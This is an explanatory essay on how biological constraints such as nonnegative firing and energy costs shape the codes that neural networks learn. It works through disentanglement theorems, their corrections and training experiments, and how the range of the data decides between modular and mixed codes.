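# How biological constraints shape the algorithms that neural networks learn

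## Algorithms, neurons and biological detail

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units until it turns inputs into useful outputs. Its algorithm is the steps that take it from input to output, described without specifying which unit does what. Its implementation is how particular neurons and connections carry out those steps. Two networks can share an algorithm and differ in implementation, much as two people can do the same long division in different handwriting. It is harder to say how far the algorithm itself depends on the kind of hardware that learned it, and whether a brain built from other parts would have learned to navigate or remember by the same steps.

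In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that the brain's algorithms depend heavily on its biology, but that surprisingly few biological details are responsible. Their main candidates are nonnegativity (a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative) and energy use (spikes and strong connections use a lot of energy).

### Marr's levels

The vocabulary for this debate comes largely from David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT, whose book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device. His example was a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits our intuitions that buying nothing should cost nothing and that the order of the goods should not change the total. The second level describes the representation and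 algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level describes the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, even though the two have nothing physical in common.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and accepted that the choice of an algorithm depends partly on the hardware that must run it. An earlier working paper, Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), uses the Fourier transform as an example. This computation, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, can be carried out by several algorithms. An engineer with fast digital memory and adders will use a serial method, the Fast Fourier Transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method. Brains can add wires easily because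 they grow individually and in three dimensions. A brain therefore has vastly more connections than nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer of Marr's day had about as many connections as gates. This difference favours parallel algorithms in the brain and serial ones in the computer.

The idea that hardware influences algorithms predates Whittington and Dorrell. They add a claim about how tightly hardware and algorithm are coupled, and which parts of the hardware are responsible. They also want to infer the algorithm from the measured behaviour of neurons, where Marr had advised "extreme caution".

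### Rate neurons and trained networks

Real neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Most models in this field drop the individual spikes and keep only the firing rate. In such a rate model a neuron multiplies each input by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. For a whole layer of neurons,

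r = f(Wx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the biases, f the activation function and r the resulting activities. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the common choices for f. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is f(x) = max(x, 0): it passes positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squashes every sum into the range between −1 and 1. Take a neuron with inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −2, and a bias of 0.2. Its sum is −0.3. With ReLU the neuron is silent, and with tanh its activity is about −0.29, which no firing rate can be. Nonnegativity therefore enters a model, or fails to, with the choice of a single function.

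A recurrent network feeds its own activity back in, so that its state at one moment depends on the moment before:

c(t) = W_r r(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b, and r(t) = f(c(t)).

The quantity c resembles a neuron's voltage or input current, and r its firing rate. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, which trains 200 such networks to make decisions from several senses at once, uses a ReLU to convert c to r. Voltages in those networks can therefore be negative but firing rates cannot, as in biological neurons. Yang and Wang note that tanh is also a frequent choice in recurrent networks. Because tanh can output negative values, many models of the brain have units that can have negative firing rates, which is impossible for biological neurons.

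Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the targets, and at each step an optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers often add a second term to the loss, λ ΣW², which is the sum of all squared weights times a constant λ. This term, called L2 regularisation, discourages large weights and is usually used in machine learning to help a network perform well on data it was not trained on. Whittington and Dorrell interpret a penalty on weights as the resources the brain uses for strong synapses, and a similar penalty on activities as the resources it uses for spikes. They acknowledge that nobody knows which penalty applies in the brain.

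The modeller cannot tell from any of this which algorithm the network will find. With enough units, these networks can approximate any function, and many different settings of the weights will solve the same task. Success at the task doesn't reveal the algorithm either, and Yang and Wang treat a network that performs a task perfectly as only the starting point for analysing how it does so. Researchers who have analysed trained networks have sometimes found algorithms that a programmer would be unlikely to choose. For example, networks trained on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) compute their answers using Fourier components.

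Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover, from a trained network's weights and activities, the algorithm that the network runs. Older methods only found which inputs or units correlate with the network's behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) states the field's working assumptions, which are that activities encode the variables of an internal computation ("features"), that successive layers combine these features in "circuits", and that the circuits add up to algorithms that people can understand to some degree. Neuroscientists try to do much the same for biological networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025) point out that both fields face the obstacle that single neurons typically respond to several human-understandable concepts at once. Some dopamine neurons, for instance, encode both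 the value of a stimulus and its salience.

### Details that constrain and details that serve

Brains contain far more than weighted sums. They have ion channels, branching dendrites, dozens of chemical messengers, and glia (the non-neuronal cells that support neurons). Whittington and Dorrell sort such details by asking whether they constrain the algorithm or merely serve it. Their analogy is a computer chip. The way a manufacturer dopes the silicon is vital to the chip, which would not work otherwise, but it rules out no program. A limit on memory does rule some programs out. Among biological details, they place redundant ion channels on the serving side, because these keep a neuron's electrical behaviour steady when the temperature changes, whatever the neuron happens to be computing. Local learning rules constrain. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should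 change, needs exact information about connections further downstream, and a synapse has no obvious access to it. (Having given this example, Whittington and Dorrell set learning rules aside and concentrate on the finished network.)

They think the constraining details are few because crude models have a record of success. Theories of dopamine as a learning signal, or of the circuit that tracks which way an animal is heading, use point neurons and synaptic weights, with no dendrites, glia or spike timing, yet they predict what single neurons do. This is decent evidence that the omitted details were not needed to reproduce those recordings. It is weaker evidence that the included details were needed, since a model can fit well even if some of its ingredients contribute nothing.

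Much of the argument depends on cells that help animals find their way. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (Dickmann, Korte and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these cells. A place cell, found in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is in one location and is nearly silent elsewhere. A grid cell, found in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. An object-vector cell, also in the medial entorhinal cortex, fires when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, whatever the object is.

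Whittington and Dorrell think cell types such as grid cells and object-vector cells look like a modular code. In a modular code, each neuron depends on at most one source variable, meaning one of the separate quantities in the world that the network has to represent. In mixed selectivity, a neuron depends on two or more source variables, like the dopamine neurons that Ba and colleagues describe. Brains show both, so a theory that explains modular codes must also predict when mixed ones occur.

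### Three symmetries

A symmetry here is a change to the neurons that leaves the computation unchanged. Whittington and Dorrell use three symmetries.

Scale symmetry means that a neuron's output can be scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down to compensate. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias double, it fires twice as fast, but halving its outgoing weights keeps its effect on the rest of the network the same. Permutation symmetry means that two neurons can be swapped, together with all their connections, without changing anything except their labels.

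Rotational symmetry takes an example. Suppose that two neurons represent the brightness p of a light and the loudness q of a tone, each between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 has activity p and neuron 2 has activity q. A third neuron reads them with weights 2 and 1, so its output is 2p + q. Now rotate the pair of activities by 45 degrees. Neuron 1 becomes (p − q)/√2 and neuron 2 becomes (p + q)/√2. Rotate the readout weights in the same way, to 1/√2 and 3/√2, and the output is

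(p − q)/2 + 3(p + q)/2 = 2p + q,

as before.

| Brightness, loudness | Activities before rotation | Activities after rotation | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 3 |

The network computes the same thing before and after the rotation, but an experimenter recording from it would describe its neurons differently. A tuning curve plots a neuron's activity against some quantity in the world. Before the rotation, neuron 1 has a rising tuning curve for brightness and a flat one for loudness. Afterwards, its activity rises with brightness and falls with loudness, while neuron 2, which had responded only to loudness, rises with both. The rotation has turned a modular code into a mixed one. In general, if R is a rotation, replacing the activities r by Rr and the readout weights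 W by WRᵀ leaves the output unchanged, for any number of neurons and any angle, because RᵀR is the identity and so WRᵀRr = Wr.

Each symmetry has a constraint that is supposed to break it:

- Energy cost breaks scale symmetry, because turning a neuron up or down changes what the network pays.
- Nonnegativity breaks rotational symmetry, because most rotations would push some activity below zero.
- Constraints that differ from neuron to neuron, such as the length of its wiring or its genetic cell type, break permutation symmetry, because neurons are then no longer interchangeable.

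Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight α and one outgoing weight β, and the task requires only that αβ = 1. An L2 penalty removes the freedom to rescale the weights, because α² + β² is 2 when α = β = 1 but just over 16 when α = 4 and β = 1/4. A penalty on firing alone would not fix the scale, because activity could shrink without limit while the outgoing weights grew to compensate. Something else, such as a penalty on those weights, has to stop this.

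The table illustrates the claim about rotation, since its value of −0.71 is not a possible firing rate. Adding a constant to neuron 1 would raise it above zero but require extra spikes, so the argument needs an energy penalty as well as nonnegativity. The form of the penalty also matters. Whittington and Dorrell note that every regulariser except L2 breaks rotational symmetry by itself. In the second row of the table, the squared activities sum to 1 before and after the rotation, so an L2 penalty is the same for both codes. The plain sum of activities rises from 1 to 1.41, so a penalty on that sum would favour the modular code.

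Their short account omits that a population's activities can be rotated freely only when everything around the population is linear. An activation function works on each unit separately, so applying ReLU or tanh to rotated sums does not generally give the rotated version of the old activities. Activities in a tanh network can be negative, but they still can't be rotated freely. Comparing a ReLU network with a linear one is therefore not enough to show that nonnegativity in particular produces modular codes.

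### A weaker and a stronger claim

Whittington and Dorrell describe biological details that constrain both algorithms and their implementations, two claims that are easy to confuse. The claim that biological constraints determine which algorithm a network learns is stronger than the claim that they determine how neurons implement it.

The symmetry argument supports only the weaker claim. A symmetry by definition leaves the computation unchanged, so a constraint that breaks one only selects among networks that compute the same thing. In the example above, nonnegativity determines whether neuron 1 is a brightness cell, but not whether the network should compute 2p + q or by what steps. The argument would still explain why electrode recordings in some parts of the brain show such tidy cells. But a theory could correctly predict every tuning curve in the entorhinal cortex even if the task alone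 determined the algorithm.

Supporting the stronger claim requires a task that at least two algorithms can solve, and a constraint that gives one of them a lower penalty or makes it easier to learn. Whittington and Dorrell give an example, a small variant of the XOR problem in which the penalty on the weights determines which of two solutions a network learns. They also point to networks trained to remember sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks learn to hold each item in its own slot, as prefrontal cortex appears to, while recurrent networks with an added external memory learn to track their position in the sequence, much as the hippocampal formation tracks position in space. In these networks the hardware does select the algorithm, but through the architecture rather than through nonnegative firing rates or an energy penalty.

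The two claims call for different experiments. To test the weaker one, a researcher can add or remove a constraint and see whether the tuning of single units changes while the method stays the same. To support the stronger one, the researcher has to show that the method itself changes, which requires knowing the original method. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that researchers seldom know this. "Our thesis is a long way from substantiated," they write, since a convincing demonstration would require knowing both what a brain area computes and how. In vision, the most studied sense, nobody knows the algorithm, and often nobody knows the task either. Most of their argument rests instead on the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

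## Why nonnegative firing and energy costs separate variables

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a simple case of the weaker claim, that biological constraints determine how neurons implement an algorithm. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, they showed that if activity cannot be negative, the linear code for independent source variables that uses the least energy is modular. Machine learning researchers, who have long tried to build networks whose units each represent one understandable quantity, usually call such a code "disentangled".

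The proof draws on older ideas. Horace Barlow, in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), proposed that neurons remove redundancy from their inputs, so that different neurons carry independent information. His proposal is one root of the efficient coding hypothesis, which Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, in *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026), summarise as the idea that neurons encode the information they need as efficiently as possible. Lee and Seung's *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000) is about a method that approximates a table of data by the product of two tables without negative entries. On images, the method tends to find localised parts, because parts that can only be added cannot cancel one another. Mark Plumbley's *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2002) is about recovering independent signals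 from their mixtures when the signals are never negative. Whittington and colleagues let the source variables take either sign and required the neurons' firing to be nonnegative instead. They wanted to explain why nonnegativity makes single neurons selective, which earlier researchers had mostly observed rather than derived.

### The cost of a baseline

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so it needs some way to represent variables that can be negative, such as an animal's position to the left or right of the centre of a room. One solution is for the neuron to fire at a baseline rate when the animal is at the centre, faster when it is on the right and slower when it is on the left. The baseline uses energy, and a neuron that mixes several variables needs a higher one because sometimes all of them lower its firing rate at once.

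Theorem 1 makes this precise. There are k independent source variables, e₁ to e_k, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. A population of n units represents them linearly:

z = Me + b,

where M is a table of weights and b a list of biases. No activity may fall below zero, and the variances of the units must add up to a fixed amount C. (Without this second condition the cheapest population would be a silent one.) Under these conditions, the codes with the lowest mean squared activity are all modular. In terms of the weights, each row of M has at most one nonzero entry.

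The proof starts from the fact that the mean square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Since the source variables average zero, a unit's mean activity is simply its bias, and so

E[z_j²] = Var(z_j) + b_j².

The total variance is fixed, which leaves only the biases to economise on. Unit j's weighted sum is lowest when every variable sits at whichever extreme pushes the sum down, and it then equals −a(|M_j1| + … + |M_jk|). The bias has to cancel this worst case. Independence guarantees that the worst case can happen, although *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that the possibility of joint extremes matters here, rather than independence as such. Setting each bias to the smallest permitted value and adding up the squares gives

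E‖z‖² = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk||M_jl|.

The first term does not depend on how the variables are divided among the units. The second term is the extra energy cost of mixing variables, and it is zero only if no unit has nonzero weights on more than one variable.

Two variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 have a = 1 and σ² = 1/3. In a mixed code, one unit weights them by 0.8 and −0.6, and another by 0.6 and 0.8. Each weighted sum has variance 1/3 and can fall to −1.4, so each unit needs a bias of 1.4 to keep its activity nonnegative. The mean squared activity is then 1/3 + 1.96 = 2.29 per unit, or about 4.59 for the pair. If each unit instead represents one variable with a weight of 1, a bias of 1 is enough, and the mean squared activity is 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 per unit, or about 2.67 for the pair. The mixed code carries the same information but uses 72 per cent more energy.

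The mixed code in this example is the modular one rotated by about 37 degrees. Other angles give the following costs:

| Rotation | Weights of unit 1 | Bias of each unit | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| 5° | 1.00, −0.09 | 1.08 | 3.01 |
| 15° | 0.97, −0.26 | 1.22 | 3.67 |
| 37° | 0.80, −0.60 | 1.40 | 4.59 |
| 45° | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 | 4.67 |
| 90° | 0.00, −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

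At 90 degrees the code is modular again, with the two units having exchanged variables. Any rotation in between mixes the variables and raises the cost, and even 5 degrees adds 13 per cent. Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this geometrically. When one unit's activity is plotted against the other's, the possible activities fill a square. An upright square fits snugly into the corner where both activities are positive, but a tilted one has to sit further out, where the activities are larger.

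Theorem 1 requires the population to vary by a certain amount, but not to represent every variable. A single unit with activity √2(e₁ + 1) has variance 2/3 and uses 2.67 units of energy, exactly as much as the two separate units combined, but it does not represent e₂ at all.

### When the network sees only mixtures

Theorem 2 drops the assumption that the network receives the source variables one by one. The network now receives only data x = De, where D mixes the variables, much as a microphone picks up several voices at once. A linear readout of the network's activities, Wz plus a constant, must reconstruct x without error. This requirement replaces the condition on the variance and forces the population to represent every variable, since the data depend on all of them.

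The squared readout weights must also add up to a fixed total, K, and the columns of D, which are the patterns that the individual variables leave in the data, must be perpendicular to one another and equally long. When all the conditions hold, every nonnegative linear code that uses the least energy is modular, so the network separates variables that it has only received in combination.

Exact reconstruction requires WM = D. If the weights in M shrink, those in W have to grow, so fixing K limits how small the variance of the units can be. For columns of length s, their total variance is at least k²σ²s²/K. Many codes reach this minimum, both modular and rotated, so reconstruction alone doesn't determine the code. Mixing uses extra energy by Theorem 1, so the lowest-energy code is modular, with energy (σ² + a²)k²s²/K.

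In practice, an L2 penalty on the weights serves the same purpose as fixing K, because it stops activity from shrinking while the readout weights grow to compensate. With a penalty of strength β on the readout weights, the total cost of the best code for the two uniform variables (with s = 1) is 16/(3K) + βK. For β = 1/3, this is lowest at K = 4, where activities and weights each contribute 4/3. In this setting, the weight penalty has the same value for the modular code and its rotations.

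The weight penalty is neutral between mixed and separate encodings when the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular. The columns of a random mixing matrix are nearly perpendicular if there are many measurements and few variables. The typical cosine between two columns is about 0.14 with 50 measurements and 0.41 with six. If two variables leave similar patterns in the data, the weight penalty is lower when their encodings are also similar, which can conflict with the pressure to separate them. For this case, Whittington and colleagues gave only an informal argument that the variables should still separate when the weight penalty is weak.

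Dorrell and colleagues later solved the problem for linear mixtures with any degree of overlap between the patterns. They optimised the table of dot products between the population's responses to each pair of data points, rather than the activities themselves. This makes the problem convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. They derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the optimal code to recover the source variables. Overlap between the patterns can cause the optimal code to mix variables it would otherwise separate, or to separate variables it would otherwise mix.

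### A correction to Theorem 2

Whittington and colleagues originally stated Theorem 2 for any representation that predicts the data through a linear readout, whether or not the representation was linear in the source variables. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof after the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. In the corrected version, Whittington and colleagues assume linearity and give an example showing that the theorem is false without it.

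The example rotates the same two uniform variables by 45 degrees to give u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Two ReLU units represent u, one active when u is positive and the other when it is negative, and two more represent v in the same way. Subtracting the members of a pair recovers u or v exactly. All four units depend on both source variables. Their mean squared activities sum to 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total of squared readout weights. The total is lower because the paired units have no baseline activity. When both variables are zero, all four are silent, while the two active units of the linear code each fire at about 0.71.

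The squared activities of the four units in the example always add up to u² + v², which equals e₁² + e₂² at any angle of rotation. A modular version, with one pair of units for e₁ and one for e₂, therefore has the same energy cost of 2/3. With paired units, rotation again leaves the energy cost unchanged, so nonnegativity and an L2 energy cost together no longer favour the modular code over the mixed ones.

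Real nervous systems use such pairs. In the retina, ON cells respond to increases in a signal and OFF cells to decreases. Dorrell and colleagues find that splitting a variable this way is efficient when the variable is dense, like the uniform variables in the example, but not when it is sparse, meaning close to zero most of the time. The theorems therefore correctly describe linear codes with a baseline, but they do not prove that a ReLU network must become modular. The evidence that ReLU networks become modular comes from training them.

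### Supervised networks and autoencoders

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on a loss that combined task error with penalties on squared activities, squared weights, and negative activities. Some networks used a ReLU instead of the penalty on negative activities. The source variables were known, so the researchers could check what each unit had learned to represent.

They scored the result using mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about a variable. For each active unit, they divided its highest mutual information with any one variable by its total over all variables. They then averaged these ratios and rescaled the average so that 0 means each unit is equally informative about all variables and 1 means each unit is informative about only one. The score deliberately ignores how many units represent the same variable, because this number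 doesn't matter in the theory. Four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, have exactly the same total energy penalty as the original.

The simplest task had six independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs were a random rotation of these variables, the targets were a random linear mixture of them, and there were 200,000 examples. A linear network with one hidden layer of 188 units learned to predict the targets. Without the constraints, its hidden units mixed the variables. With all the constraints, the network split into separate subnetworks, one for each variable. This held across five random starts, even though Theorem 2 requires the mixture to have perpendicular columns, and the columns of a random mixture with only six outputs are far from perpendicular.

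Whittington and colleagues then removed each constraint in turn, and the mixing returned every time. The theory accounts for all three results. If negative activity is allowed, no unit needs a baseline. If activity isn't penalized, a high baseline adds nothing to the loss. If weights aren't penalized, activity can shrink toward zero. The ablations also count against a looser statement in the same paper, that a penalty on either activities or weights is sufficient, because this network needed both.

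In deep networks, which layers became modular depended on the data. With five hidden layers of ReLU units and the same linear data, every layer became modular. Whittington and colleagues then cubed each input while leaving the targets unchanged. Because each input was a mixture of the source variables, cubing it produced terms in which the variables multiply one another, which no linear step can undo. After training on these data, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones became modular.

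The last hidden layer is the easiest to explain because it feeds a linear readout and the target is linear in the source variables. Earlier layers still have to undo the cubes, which takes nonlinear computation. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that the constraints push every layer to be as linear and as modular as its task permits. If they are right, modular neurons should be more common in later brain areas than near the senses, and finding mixed neurons in an early area would not count against the theory. This makes the theory harder to refute, unless someone can determine independently where in the brain the nonlinear computation ends.

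In the supervised tasks, the targets determined which information the network had to keep. An autoencoder has no separate targets and learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a small middle layer, called the latent layer. Here the data were 50 measurements, each a random linear mixture of the six variables, and the latent layer had ten units, four more than necessary. A linear autoencoder recovered the six variables in separate units only when all the constraints were present.

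In a harder test, Whittington and colleagues generated the 50 measurements by passing the variables through a random ReLU network, and trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers on each side of the latent layer. Again, only the constrained networks became modular. The theorems do not cover this case, so it is better evidence that the effect extends beyond linear codes. However, the source variables were still independent and uniform, which favours separation.

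### Images

The last machine-learning test used Shapes3D, a standard set of artificial images that vary in six known ways. The networks were variational autoencoders, whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent unit instead of a single value. Training penalises the resulting distributions for differing from a standard bell curve. The baseline was the β-VAE, a popular method that multiplies this penalty by a factor β to encourage latent units to vary independently.

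Whittington and colleagues passed the means through a ReLU and penalised the weights in part of the decoder. They added no penalty on activity because the bell-curve penalty already keeps it small. Stronger weight penalties gave better separation, and the scores were generally higher than those of any β-VAE they trained. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE improved its scores too. The constrained networks also reconstructed the images well.

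On a second dataset, dSprites, the β-VAEs that best separated the variables reconstructed images poorly because they had stopped using some latent units. The constrained networks again did both well, but the one that Whittington and colleagues examined closely had also stopped using a latent unit.

The theorems predict modularity, where each unit carries information about only one variable, but these image scores measure something slightly different. For comparison with earlier work, Whittington and colleagues used the mutual information gap, which is high when information about each variable is concentrated in one unit. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) calls this property compactness and distinguishes it from modularity. A perfectly modular network with two units per variable would have a poor gap score. Changing one latent unit at a time altered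 mostly a single feature of the scene in the generated image, which supports the prediction more directly.

Networks can also learn to separate variables without a nonnegativity constraint. Hsu and colleagues, including Whittington, restricted each latent unit to a small set of learned values, which could be negative, and added an unusually strong weight penalty. Their network scored 0.99 out of 1 for modularity on Shapes3D. They found that both the restriction and the penalty were necessary.

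The light and tone example suggests why limiting the number of activity levels a unit can have has a similar effect. If brightness and loudness can each be only 0 or 1, a modular unit needs two levels. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each unit needs three. Finding modular units in a trained network therefore doesn't show that nonnegativity produced them. The ablations are much better evidence because they change only the constraint.

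### Nonnegativity or sparsity

A ReLU prevents negative activity and also makes activity sparse, because it leaves many units at exactly zero. Sparse codes have long produced interpretable units, and AI researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in language models. This gives reason to suspect that sparsity also helps separate the variables here.

Whittington and colleagues argue that sparsity alone does not separate the variables. They repeated the six-variable task with a sparsity penalty (the sum of the absolute activities) in place of their nonnegativity and energy constraints. Individual units still mixed variables at every penalty strength they tried. A sparsity penalty on the weights did not separate the variables either.

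The two uniform variables show why. The table gives the mean sum of absolute activities for a modular code and for the same code rotated by 45 degrees:

| How the code treats negative values | Modular | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Allows them | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Removes them with a baseline | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Splits each variable into a pair of units | 1.00 | 0.94 |

If activities can be negative, the sparsity penalty breaks rotational symmetry, as every penalty except L2 does, but for these data it slightly favours mixing. Once nonnegativity forces the units to have a baseline, the same penalty strongly favours the modular code. This fits with *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, which extends the result to measures of activity other than the mean square.

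The last row fits the theory less well. With pairs of ON and OFF units, a penalty on total firing would slightly favor mixing, even though no activity is negative. In the theorems, nonnegativity combined with a baseline separates uniform variables. A network that can avoid the baseline therefore loses most of the pressure to separate them.

The argument against sparsity is also limited to variables that vary freely and are rarely near zero. With categories, exactly one of several possibilities holds at a time. For this case, Whittington and colleagues proved that when activity is nonnegative and the total of squared readout weights is fixed, the representation that uses the least energy gives each category its own units. The readout is most efficient when the activity patterns for different categories are perpendicular, and nonnegative patterns can be perpendicular only if they share no active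 units. In simulations with six categories, their constraints produced this code, but so did an ordinary sparsity penalty. They accept that sparsity could explain equally well why some cells respond to a single category.

A recent experiment suggests that sparsity plays a larger role. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study networks that learn to classify data. They prove that nonnegative activity and an energy cost force each unit to represent one variable when there are exactly as many units as variables. Their source variables are nonnegative and exponentially distributed, so small values are common and large ones rare. They compared these with variables that lie on the surface of a sphere, training networks with and without a final ReLU from ten random starts.

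All the networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture. Individual units came to represent single variables only when the variables were sparse and the network used a ReLU. This separation was slow, but a weight penalty sped it up considerably. On the sphere, the units stayed mixed even with a ReLU.

Nonnegativity can separate variables that are not sparse. The uniform variables that Whittington and colleagues used are not sparse at all, and their constrained networks still separated them. Comparing exponential variables with data on a sphere can make sparsity seem necessary, but the two differ both in how sparse the variables are and in which combinations of values can occur, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. A sphere looks the same from every direction, so if the data cover it evenly, the lowest value of a weighted sum depends only on the overall length of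 the weights, not on how they are divided among the variables. Every rotation then requires the same baseline, and the reasoning behind Theorem 1 predicts no preference for a modular code.

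## How the range of the data decides between separate and mixed codes

The worst case that sets a neuron's baseline in Theorem 1 may never occur if the variables are dependent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for any dataset. Under the same constraints, a linear network should keep variables in separate units if their extreme values occur together, and mix them if enough of those joint extremes are missing. Independent variables therefore always belong in separate units, but strongly dependent variables can too.

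### Comparing the baselines

Take a unit that responds to two variables, each with an average of zero:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b.

The alternative is a pair of units, one with activity w₁s₁ + b₁ and the other with activity w₂s₂ + b₂. As before, each bias is the smallest that keeps activity nonnegative:

b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), b₁ = −min(w₁s₁), b₂ = −min(w₂s₂).

If the variables are uncorrelated, the mixed unit has mean squared activity w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b², where the angle brackets denote averages. The separate units have the same first two terms, followed by b₁² + b₂². Mixing therefore saves energy if

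b² < b₁² + b₂².

When both weighted variables can reach their lowest values together, b equals b₁ + b₂. Then b² exceeds b₁² + b₂² by 2b₁b₂, so separate codes are better than mixed ones. When the variables can't reach their lowest values together, b can be smaller, and a mixed code may be better.

Suppose again that s₁ and s₂ are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. The squared biases add up to 2 for two separate units and to 4 for units rotated by 45 degrees, which carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

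Keeping only the points where |s₁| + |s₂| is at most c, with c between 1 and 2, cuts off all four corners. Each variable can still reach −1, so the separate units need the same biases as before. The rotated units now fall only to −c/√2, so their squared biases add up to c².

| Largest allowed \|s₁\| + \|s₂\| | Share of the square removed | Squared biases, separate units | Squared biases, rotated units |
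|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (full square) | 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 8% | 2 | 2.56 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 17% | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 32% | 2 | 1.44 |

The code switches between separate and mixed at c = √2. The variables remain uncorrelated in every row because the cuts are symmetric. The rotation doesn't change the total variance or the weight cost, so the difference in energy comes entirely from the missing corners.

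### The ellipse test

Correlation adds one term to the comparison. If s₁ and s₂ tend to rise together, a unit that adds them varies more and uses more energy, while a unit that subtracts one from the other varies less. For any number of variables, the general condition for separate units is that

(min Σ_j w_j s_j)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²

for every choice of weights that mixes at least two variables. (The formula assumes that each variable's sign makes its minimum at least as close to the average as its maximum.)

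The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. For a given strength of encoding, the weight penalty is lowest when the variables have perpendicular patterns of activity, as they always do when separate units encode them. Because the separate code is at this minimum, a very small change to it hardly affects the weight penalty. Adding a tiny mixed unit therefore lowers the total penalty whenever it reduces activity, so a single violated inequality is enough for the optimal code to contain mixed units.

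Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues also give the condition a geometric form. For two variables, build the table

F = [ (min s₁)², −⟨s₁s₂⟩ ; −⟨s₁s₂⟩, (min s₂)² ]

and draw the points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. When F is positive definite, as it often is, these points form an ellipse. The optimal code is modular if the ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the data points.

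The test works because each choice of weights corresponds to a direction in the plot. How far the data extend in that direction sets the mixed unit's bias, and how far the ellipse extends marks the break-even point. In the example, both minima are −1 and the correlation is zero, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The cut edges of the square lie c/√2 from the centre. They touch the circle when c = √2, where the two codes tie in the table. At c = 1.2 the edges are 0.85 from the centre, so they cross the circle.

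Correlation tilts and stretches the ellipse, but the ellipse still touches the sides of the same box, so data that include every corner of the box always enclose it. Suppose the data consist only of the square's four corners, and s₁ and s₂ have the same sign 95 per cent of the time. Their correlation is 0.9, and the ellipse extends 1.38 from the centre along its long axis, just short of the corners at 1.41. The total penalty, variance included, is 4 for separate units and 6 for units rotated by 45 degrees. The optimal code therefore separates these variables even though they are far from independent, whereas it mixes the uncorrelated variables in the square with its corners cut to 1.2.

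### Cutting corners in trained networks

To test the theorem, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues made two datasets that differed by a single point. With that point included, the hull enclosed the ellipse and the optimal linear autoencoder was modular, but mixed units appeared when the point was removed. They then generated many more datasets and measured how far the most mixed unit's weights pointed away from a single variable. The inequalities correctly predicted which datasets gave modular codes, and larger violations generally came with more mixing. A measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not predict modularity.

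The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks, so the researchers tested only its broad implications in them. Removing corners from the data's range should cause mixing, whereas removing points from the middle, or correlating the variables without removing corners, should have much less effect. The researchers compared these changes at equal levels of statistical dependence.

Correlation also makes modularity harder to measure, because a unit that encodes only one variable necessarily carries information about any variable correlated with it. The modularity score therefore used the information a unit carries about each variable when the values of all the others are known.

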